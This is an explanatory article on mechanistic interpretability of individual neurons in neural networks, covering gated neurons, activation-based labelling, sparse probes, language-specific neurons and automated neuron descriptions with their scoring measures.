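# What individual neurons in neural networks do, and what that reveals about safety

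## What a neuron is, and three ways to say what it does

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It consists of many small units, called *neurons*, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is a single number, the neuron's *activation* on a given input. The weights are not set by hand but by training, which adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs fit the training data. The engineers who built a network can therefore state exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs without knowing what it is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out what neurons are for.

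Safety researchers care about single neurons because a behaviour that could be traced to a few of them would be easier to monitor and fix. If a model's refusal of dangerous requests depended on a few identifiable neurons, an auditor could watch those neurons for warning signs, use them to explain a failure, and perhaps repair it by changing little else. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that without such knowledge it is hard to diagnose a failure, fix it, or certify that a model is safe. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has argued that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model holds. These benefits depend on being able to locate a behaviour, which isn't possible in any useful sense if the behaviour depends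 a little on each of a hundred thousand neurons.

Suppose a neuron deep in an image classifier takes input from three earlier units, which respond to wheels, windows and fur. Its weights for them are 1, 0.5 and −1. A photograph of a car gives those units activations of 2, 1 and 0, so the weighted sum is 2.5. A photograph of a dog gives them activations of 0, 0 and 3, so the sum is −3. Many image networks then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's activation is 2.5 for the car and 0 for the dog. Researchers say the neuron "fires" on cars. A neuron in a real network has hundreds of inputs or more, and an image network usually repeats the neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the picture. Most studies count all those copies as one neuron.

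### A neuron in a language model

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the *residual stream*. Each layer has two parts that add to the stream. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by a final matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

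In a language model, "neuron" means one hidden unit in the middle of an MLP layer. Older models had neurons much like the car neuron above, with one set of input weights. Most recent ones use *gated* neurons, which have two. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families with the common gated design, SwiGLU. If x is the residual stream at one token, rescaled to a standard size, a SwiGLU neuron computes:

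activation = SiLU(gate weights · x) × (up weights · x)

contribution = activation × output vector

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The result is large and positive when x points the same way as the weights, and negative when it points the opposite way. SiLU is the function SiLU(g) = g × σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^−g) lies between 0 and 1. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28. The *output vector* is fixed once training ends, so whatever the text, the neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of that vector to the residual stream.

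If a neuron's gate score is 1 and its up score is 2, its activation is about 1.46, because SiLU(1) is about 0.73. If the gate score is −1 instead, SiLU(−1) is about −0.27 and the activation is about −0.54. With an output vector of (0.5, −1, 0), shortened here from thousands of entries, the neuron adds (0.73, −1.46, 0) to the residual stream at the first activation and (−0.27, 0.54, 0) at the second. These two vectors point in opposite directions. Researchers call each sign of the activation a *pole*, and the two poles may have quite separate meanings.

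The −0.54 activation is weak because SiLU never falls far below zero. Strong negative activations come instead from a large positive gate score and a negative up score, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. For example, a gate score of 5 and an up score of −2 give an activation of about −9.9.

Each of a neuron's two scores can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations, and the neuron can behave differently in each. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and examined one neuron in its last layer whose output vector closely matches the word "again". When both scores were negative, which happened about 17% of the time, their product was positive and the neuron made "again" more likely. The strongest of these activations occurred where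 "again" was a sensible next word, such as after "once". In 68% of cases the gate score was positive and the up score negative, so the neuron made "again" less likely, and the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both scores were positive, they found no obvious pattern, although the activation is positive here too, as it is in the clear "again" cases. So even a pole can be too coarse a unit. A tool that kept only the largest positive activations would have shown the cases with no obvious pattern and missed the clear "again" cases, which are weaker.

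Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, and twice as many poles. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online atlas. Nobody can inspect that many by hand, so most methods in this field are automatic. Researchers refer to neurons by layer and number, counting from zero. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), L3/N14335- is the negative pole of the last neuron in the fourth layer. Some newer models are *mixtures of experts*, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small MLPs, so most neurons compute nothing on a given token.

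### What makes it fire, what it writes, what depends on it

Researchers who study what a neuron does are answering at least three different questions. Some ask what makes the neuron fire, so they run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages with the strongest activations. Others ask what the neuron writes, and examine its output vector to see which next tokens it makes more or less likely. A third group asks which behaviour depends on the neuron, which requires changing its activation and observing the effect on the model's output. In sorting earlier work, Gerstner and Schütze judge that studies of what makes neurons fire may be the most common.

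These descriptions can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose one researcher finds that a neuron in a chatbot fires on the names of medicines, such as ibuprofen, insulin and amoxicillin. A second ignores the text, inspects the neuron's output vector, and finds that it raises the scores of "mg", "tablet" and "dose". A third sets the activation to zero and asks the model a few hundred medical questions. The doses in the answers stay correct, because dozens of other neurons also raise the score of "mg". But the closing advice to check with a pharmacist disappears from a third of the answers, because neurons in a later layer depended on this neuron's output. The three researchers might call it a medicine-name neuron, a dosage neuron and a pharmacist-warning neuron. Each label correctly answers its own question, but nobody could have worked out any one of them from the other two.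 An engineer who wanted to protect the warning and searched for it in a catalogue of firing descriptions would have missed this neuron.

Real neurons show the same gap. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatically generated description of when the neuron fires doesn't refer to that name. What makes it fire looks like a jumble of hacking and scripture, even though its effect on those two prompts is the same. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it subtracts its output vector, and a researcher has to reverse the vector before reading "John" off it.

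Arora and colleagues give a case where the description of when a neuron fires is more closely related to its tested effect on behaviour. One neuron pole in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct carries the automatic description *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*. They multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of the questions, changing this neuron could flip the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas). The description is right about where the neuron fires, but the intervention was needed to show that the model's step from state to capital depends on the neuron.

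### Terms for the methods

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property of the input from activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it.

To learn what the network uses, researchers change neurons' activations and observe the effect. *Ablation* replaces a neuron's activation with zero or with its average over many texts. Zero is simpler, but a neuron's activation may rarely be zero in normal use, in which case setting it to zero puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. Arora and colleagues use the average in their main tests for that reason. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If copying one neuron's activation from a run on "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France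 is" moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that neuron carries part of the difference between the two prompts.

*Steering* turns activations up or down, or adds a chosen vector to the residual stream, to change what the model does. Its results are easy to overinterpret. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each neuron of Qwen3-8B separately, both up and down, and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. But each push was at least half the typical size of the whole residual stream at that neuron's layer. The results show what a neuron's output vector can do to a model at that strength, but they give little evidence about what the model relies on the neuron for in ordinary use.

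Intervening on half a million neurons one at a time is slow. *Attribution* is a faster way to estimate how much each neuron contributed to an output. It usually relies on gradients, which measure how much the output would shift for a tiny change in a neuron's activation. Researchers can score every neuron at once this way and then check the highest-scoring ones by ablation.

A neuron is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it changes the behaviour. A set of neurons is *sufficient* if the behaviour remains when researchers remove all the other neurons under test. Neurons can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. In the invented chatbot, for example, the medicine neuron is not necessary for correct doses, because other neurons compensate when it is removed. A *circuit* is a small set of connected components that together carry out a behaviour. A *safety neuron* is one that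 a study selects because safe behaviour, usually refusal, appears to depend on it.

The remaining terms describe a problem that turned much of the field away from neurons. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image network, fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, but three or five concepts can each have a direction if the directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread showed that training can produce this arrangement by itself when each concept is rare in the data. If language models work this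 way, any one neuron holds fragments of many concepts. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from that view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, but Cammarata reopened the dispute in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence.

Researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. The "John" neuron is polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but not when judged by what it adds. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explicitly make a related choice in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They describe neurons first by the computation they take part in, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate them as secondary.

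Researchers who accept superposition usually use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An early one turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them easier to name than the neurons. Arora and colleagues object that the re-expression is approximate and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Sparse autoencoders also need extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, make the same point about probes, which need labelled examples, whereas a model's neurons are there from the start.

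## Recording what makes a neuron fire

In early studies, people worked out what makes a neuron fire by looking through the inputs that activated it most strongly, which is too slow for large networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this inspection with labelled images and an overlap score. It studied image classifiers such as AlexNet, which are now long out of date, but many later methods also record activations on inputs whose content is known and measure how well the activations match that content.

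### Scoring neurons against labelled images

Bau and colleagues combined several image collections in which people had marked which pixels show which concepts. The combined set covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They ran a trained network on every image and recorded each neuron's activation at every position, which gives a coarse map of where in the image the neuron fires.

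For each neuron, they then set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarged the map to the size of the image, marked every pixel above the threshold, and compared the marked pixels with the pixels labelled as, say, "lamp":

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

This ratio, *intersection over union*, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels over the whole set, 3,000 pixels carry the label "lamp", and 400 pixels are in both groups. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the score is about 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and gave it the label with that score. They rated each layer by how many different concepts had a detector in it.

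Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, had paid raters check the automatic labels for neurons in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. People could agree on a description for 194 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer. Among these neurons, 114 responded to objects, 23 to textures, 21 to scenes, 16 to parts of objects, 12 to colours and 8 to materials. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for them, against 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, largely because the image set had few labels for simple patterns and the method can only assign labels from that set. Most of the first-layer neurons that people could describe responded to colours, and only two to objects.

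None of this shows that single neurons are the right thing to label, and earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this by *rotating* the layer, replacing its 256 activations with 256 random weighted sums of them, chosen so that no information is lost. With two neurons, for example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the activations (3, 0) into (2.12, 2.12). Anyone who knows the angle can recover the original numbers, but what was in one neuron is now spread over two. If meaning were equally common in every direction, the rotated layer should have had about as many detectors as before, but it had detectors for 80% fewer concepts.

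So the concepts lined up with single neurons far more than chance would explain, but the network could be almost as accurate without this alignment. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on rotated activations, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. The alignment also depended on the training method. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, made AlexNet slightly more accurate but left it with markedly fewer detectors.

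*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) argues that the scores are too low to conclude much from them. Even the best examples scored only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of neurons passed the 0.04 cutoff, and about a quarter of the concepts had a detector. Up to 37 neurons matched "airplane".

The scoring explains some of this. A neuron marks only about 0.5% of positions, so if a concept fills 5% of the pixels, even a neuron that never fires anywhere else can score no more than about 0.1. But the cutoff is also lenient. If the marked and labelled areas are the same size, a neuron passes when only 8% of its marked pixels fall on the concept. Freiesleben also objects that the overlap gives no evidence that the network uses the neuron to recognise the concept, and this objection is harder to answer.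 Freiesleben would say that a neuron represents a concept only if it fires on the concept and removing the neuron damages the network's handling of that concept.

### Building an input that excites a neuron

Feature visualization creates an image that strongly activates a neuron, so it needs no labelled images. Researchers start with random noise, measure the neuron's activation, and calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect it. They adjust all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, then repeat. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights instead of the image. The finished picture may contain recognisable fur, wheels or eyes, and the researcher names the neuron after them. According to Freiesleben, the pictures that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017 did much to popularise the idea that networks store concepts in single neurons.

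The pictures are less reliable than they look, because they vary with the starting noise, the random seed and the exact quantity researchers choose to maximise. Freiesleben reprints three pictures made for one neuron with slightly different settings, in which a viewer may see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. A researcher who had stopped after one run would have named the neuron after what that picture seemed to show. Minimising the activation instead of maximising it suggests different concepts again. The pictures are also ambiguous, and people who expect to find familiar concepts in them tend to do so.

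The method suits language models less well because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted by small amounts. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) reports that researchers have tried it on a small model that combines vision and language. Most work on text uses real sentences instead.

The most famous early discovery in text was the *sentiment neuron*. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They then trained a probe to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with a penalty that pushed it to use few neurons. The probe relied heavily on a single neuron, whose activation tracked the reviewer's opinion even though the network had been trained without opinion labels. The network was recurrent, a design that transformers have since replaced.

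### Probes limited to a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, made a systematic method out of a similar idea. An ordinary probe can draw on every neuron in a layer. A *sparse* probe can use at most k of them, and researchers retrain it with smaller and smaller k to see how its accuracy falls. Suppose a probe for French text scores 0.97 with 256 neurons and still scores 0.95 with one. That neuron is then nearly enough to identify French. If the score drops to 0.60 instead, the information is spread over several neurons. (These scores are invented.)

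Choosing which k neurons to keep is hard because a layer has thousands, which can be grouped in an enormous number of ways. Gurnee and colleagues usually started with a large group, kept the neurons with the biggest weights in the probe, retrained, and repeated until one neuron was left. For small k, they also used a slower algorithm that can prove it has found the best group among the candidates. They did this for more than 100 properties of text, such as its language, its parts of speech and the occupations of people it mentions. They tested every layer of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and their neurons have no gates.

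Gurnee and colleagues found signs of superposition in the early layers. For each of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", they looked for neurons that respond to the term but not to either word in other contexts. When they tested more text, many neurons that had seemed to do this almost perfectly also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. But three such neurons for "social security", all in one layer, fired on mostly different unrelated phrases, so adding up their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. The pattern of weights also suggested that roughly the first quarter of the layers relies on superposition much more than the rest.

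The middle layers contained neurons that each seemed to respond to one kind of text. Some fired almost only in French text, others in Go code or in documents from the US patent office. Gurnee and colleagues tested a few of these neurons by fixing their activation at zero. In the smallest model, removing one French neuron this way raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. They did not claim to have proved that these neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron might also respond to something so rare that no sample of text would reveal it.

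On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for a given property, but the trend varied by property. Some properties, including many facts about people, got a dedicated neuron only in larger models. For parts of speech and compound words, the number of neurons changed little with model size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that other properties split into more specific ones as models grow. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

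That kind of splitting makes the results harder to interpret. If a probe for athletes does badly with one neuron and well with several, the cause could be superposition, or the model might have one neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fired on the names of particular kinds of athlete, though most of these neurons responded to anything about the sport. A good score with one neuron can also mislead. One neuron scored above 0.95 at recognising the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the remaining activations came from section headings, which were too rare among the probe's non-title examples to lower the score.

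### Neurons for particular languages

A probe needs a separate training run for each property. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used a simpler method, which only requires counting how often each neuron fires in each language. They counted a neuron as active when its gate part, SiLU(gate score), was above zero, and ignored the up score. They then divided each language's firing rate by the sum of the rates, so that the shares add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

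entropy = −Σ share × ln(share)

The sum runs over all the languages. Entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the firing and high when the firing is evenly spread. For example, a neuron might be active on 40% of tokens in French, 2% in Spanish, 1% in Chinese and 1% in Japanese. The rates add up to 0.44, so the shares are about 0.909, 0.045, 0.023 and 0.023. Their contributions to the entropy are 0.087, 0.141, 0.086 and 0.086, for a total of about 0.40. With four equal rates, the entropy would be ln 4, or about 1.39.

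Dividing by the sum removes information about how often the neuron fires overall. A neuron with rates a hundred times lower would have the same entropy of 0.40, even though it would hardly ever fire. Tang and colleagues therefore kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and also required a high firing rate in at least one language. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, the minimum rate was 0.515, so the French neuron in the example would not have qualified.

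The method picked out about 23,000 of that model's 2.29 million neurons. When Tang and colleagues set the Chinese neurons to zero, GPT-4's average score for the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. Switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. One answer in Chinese became a jumble of traditional characters and English phrases. Most of the selected neurons were in the first and last few layers. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, probably because the two languages share many characters.

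Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, used such neurons to control which language a model answers in. They asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each of 21 languages. They switched off the neurons for the question's language and, for each neuron of a target language, added its average activation in that language to its current value. The model answered in the target language up to 55% of the time. An earlier method, which replaced the activations with fixed values, reached 43% on the same test. The model was easier to force into languages that are common in training data, such as German and Japanese, than into rare ones. These percentages measure only which language the model answered in, and Gurgurov and colleagues say the quality of the forced answers needs more study. Unlike Tang and colleagues, they found most of the neurons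 in the later layers, so the cluster in LLaMA-2's early layers may be peculiar to older models.

The method works less well when languages are similar. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to 11 programming languages and English. They struggled to isolate neurons for C# and Java, whose representations inside the models closely resemble those of several other programming languages.

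Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. They guessed that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer neurons devoted to English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another cause, that counting positive values misses many English neurons. The researchers recorded the full spread of each neuron's gate values in seven languages and selected neurons where one language's spread barely overlapped with the others. Of the English neurons they found, 63–72% had a negative average gate value on English text.

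The neurons chosen by the new method also had larger effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing their values with their averages in other languages did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as doing the same to neurons chosen by entropy. For the English neurons chosen by entropy, this replacement had no measurable effect on English. Changing those neurons could still switch a model's output into English 97% of the time, but out of English only 1% of the time. The neurons with negative averages switched it out of English 75% of the time.

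These studies also leave out the up score, because they measure only the gate part. The product of the two is positive about half the time in every language, so firing rates hardly differ and their entropy carries little information. When the researchers selected neurons by the product, the entropy method lost most of its ability to pick out neurons that matter for only one language, but the method based on the full spread of values kept most of its ability.

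### When the data changes, so does the label

A record of activations is correlational, so, like a successful probe, it does not show that the model uses what the neuron responds to. Removing a highly selective neuron sometimes does almost no harm, which is why several of the studies above also switched neurons off. A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on which texts the researcher chose.

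In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron can appear to respond to different things in different datasets. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, while those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who saw only one of these sets would have had reason to label the neuron confidently. The 25 neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets.

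Random directions (random mixtures of neurons) looked as meaningful as individual neurons. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of lists of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so a different dataset supplies a different cluster of similar sentences.

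This result may differ from the rotation test on AlexNet, where single neurons did much better than random mixtures, because the "neurons" in the BERT study were entries in the model's final output vector, not hidden units of an MLP layer. Gurnee and colleagues argue that single MLP neurons are more likely to carry separate meanings because each passes through its own nonlinear function. The entries of the residual stream don't pass through such a function, so there is little reason for concepts to line up with them.

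An MLP neuron's strongest activations can still mislead in the same way. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest Pythia model fires on a wide range of unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only that list would have concluded that the neuron had one narrow function.

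Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that some neurons are less prone to the illusion. It studies neurons that predict one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than most. It draws its examples from a large mixture of sources, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise for a neuron whose strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

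Many of the neurons that researchers had labelled by language seem to respond mainly to the language's script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted sentences in Hindi and other languages to Latin letters, leaving the words and their order unchanged. They then used the entropy method to find the set of neurons for each version. Typically, fewer than 30% of the neurons in either set were in both. The converted text did not activate the English neurons either. Shuffling the words of each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the script, changed the sets much less. An auditor who monitored Hindi conversations using only the neurons found with text in the usual script would miss more than half of the neurons that respond when people type Hindi in Latin letters.

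## Describing neurons in words and testing the descriptions

The methods above test neurons against properties that researchers chose in advance, or rely on a person to read the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. A language model can read those passages instead and describe the neuron in free text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and most later work keeps its three steps.

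### Explain, simulate and score

Researchers first collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. They show these to a second model, the *explainer*, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to. A third model, the *simulator*, then receives only the description and some fresh text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations:

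correlation = average of [(real − mean real) × (predicted − mean predicted)] / (SD of real × SD of predicted)

SD is the standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the changes in the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on "Submissions are due September" are 0, 0, 8 and 5. A simulator given the description "due dates and deadlines" might predict 1, 0, 9 and 4, which gives a correlation of 0.97. Given "academic writing", it might predict 6, 0, 0 and 0, which gives −0.55. Real scores pool tokens from many passages.

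Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and to simulate each neuron's activations from its description. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills's team searched 50,000 passages for each neuron and used the 20 that activated it most. Over 1,000 descriptions, well under 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and scores were lower for later layers and larger models.

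Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may not activate them at all. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed scores on a mixture of random passages and those that activated the neuron most. In a stricter test, they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and compared the effect on the model's output with the effect of replacing them with the neuron's average. This took too much computation to run widely, so they mostly relied on correlation. But a high correlation doesn't show what the neuron does for the model. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

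### The Transluce descriptions

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) improved the method mainly by writing many descriptions and keeping the best. Their lab, Transluce, published descriptions of both the positive and negative activations of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two are often related. For example, one neuron's most negative activations came on text about the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive ones on text about places in the east.

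The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons, then trained it further on the highest-scoring ones. They used the improved version to write 25 descriptions for each pole of every neuron in the model being studied, and chose the best with a small simulator trained for the purpose. Descriptions of the same pole can score very differently. For one pole of neuron L31/N8883, a description about technical information scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The full set of descriptions cost about 4.6 cents per neuron. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, or 13 cents each.

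On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert from the team. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, but made only about three attempts per neuron, compared with the explainer's 25. The simulator had also learned from descriptions by a similar explainer, which may have favoured the automatic ones. With a simulator that had no such training, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so the absolute score depends heavily on the simulator. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) warn that high scores from this approach in general may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the descriptions.

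### A perfect score on the wrong sample

Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 top-activating passages and five random ones, and they warn that the results don't represent the neuron's full behaviour. For example, suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of 100,000 passages. Of these, 150 are about chess, including the 20 that activate it most strongly, and the other 850 are about tax deadlines and bread recipes and activate it more weakly. The explainer sees only chess passages, so it writes "chess", which leaves out the other 850.

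The description fits all 20 top passages. Each random passage has a 0.85% chance of being about tax or bread and activating the neuron, so the chance that at least one of the five will reveal the problem is about 4%. The other 96% of the time, the description looks perfect, even though it fits only 15% of the passages that activate the neuron. An auditor who searched the catalogue for neurons that respond to tax deadlines would not find this one.

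Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations well below the top ones.

### Testing descriptions in both directions

A description can fail by covering things that don't activate the neuron or by leaving out things that do. *Precision* is the share of described items on which the neuron fires. *Recall* is the share of items activating the neuron that fit the description. If the chess neuron fires on every passage about chess, its description has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.15.

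Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for 300 of the GPT-2 neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For precision, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. For recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 which of them fit the description. They also checked the test sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

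Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. Even among the best-scoring descriptions, the neuron did not fire on about a third of the inputs that matched its description, and half of the inputs that activated it did not match. The test is somewhat harsh because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while the descriptions were based on the strongest activations.

A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" also fired on names such as Google and Facebook when they followed the word "on", and it often did not fire on days that didn't follow "on". The explainer had apparently worked from phrases like "on Wednesday" and described only the day. Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on big or major ones. In most cases, though, the words that the description didn't cover had no clear connection to it but formed a coherent group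 of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

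Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the model uses the neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They built two such tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, places and verbs. For each concept, they took the neurons whose descriptions matched it, ranked them by description score, and patched larger and larger groups from the top of the list.

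On most tasks, these groups changed the answers no more often than random groups of the same size. They beat random groups on numbers, but even there, neurons chosen directly by how well their activations tracked the concept did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen that way accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The concepts were therefore present in the neurons, but the descriptions were a poor way to identify which ones. Huang and colleagues found no task where patching a single neuron was enough, though Arora and colleagues could flip answers using only Llama's state-capital neuron.

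### Which scores fall when a description gets worse

Huang and colleagues found almost no relation between a description's original score and its results on their precision and recall test. All 300 descriptions had high original scores, which makes a relation harder to detect, but the scoring method is also part of the reason. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scoring measures by writing each as a function of the same two lists, the neuron's activation on every input and whether the description applies to that input.

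In their introductory example, a neuron fires only on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" gets perfect recall because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" gets perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog. Intersection over union, the overlap score from *Network Dissection*, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so it is the only one of the three scores that identifies the right description.

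Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests, in which they changed the labels for neurons with a known or best-matching concept. The *missing labels* test deletes a random half of the labels, as if the description were too narrow. The *extra labels* test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, as if the description were too broad. A usable measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often some of the measures did so for real neurons in image and language models.

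| Measure | Lower score with missing labels | Lower score with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation on a uniform sample | 99% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% |

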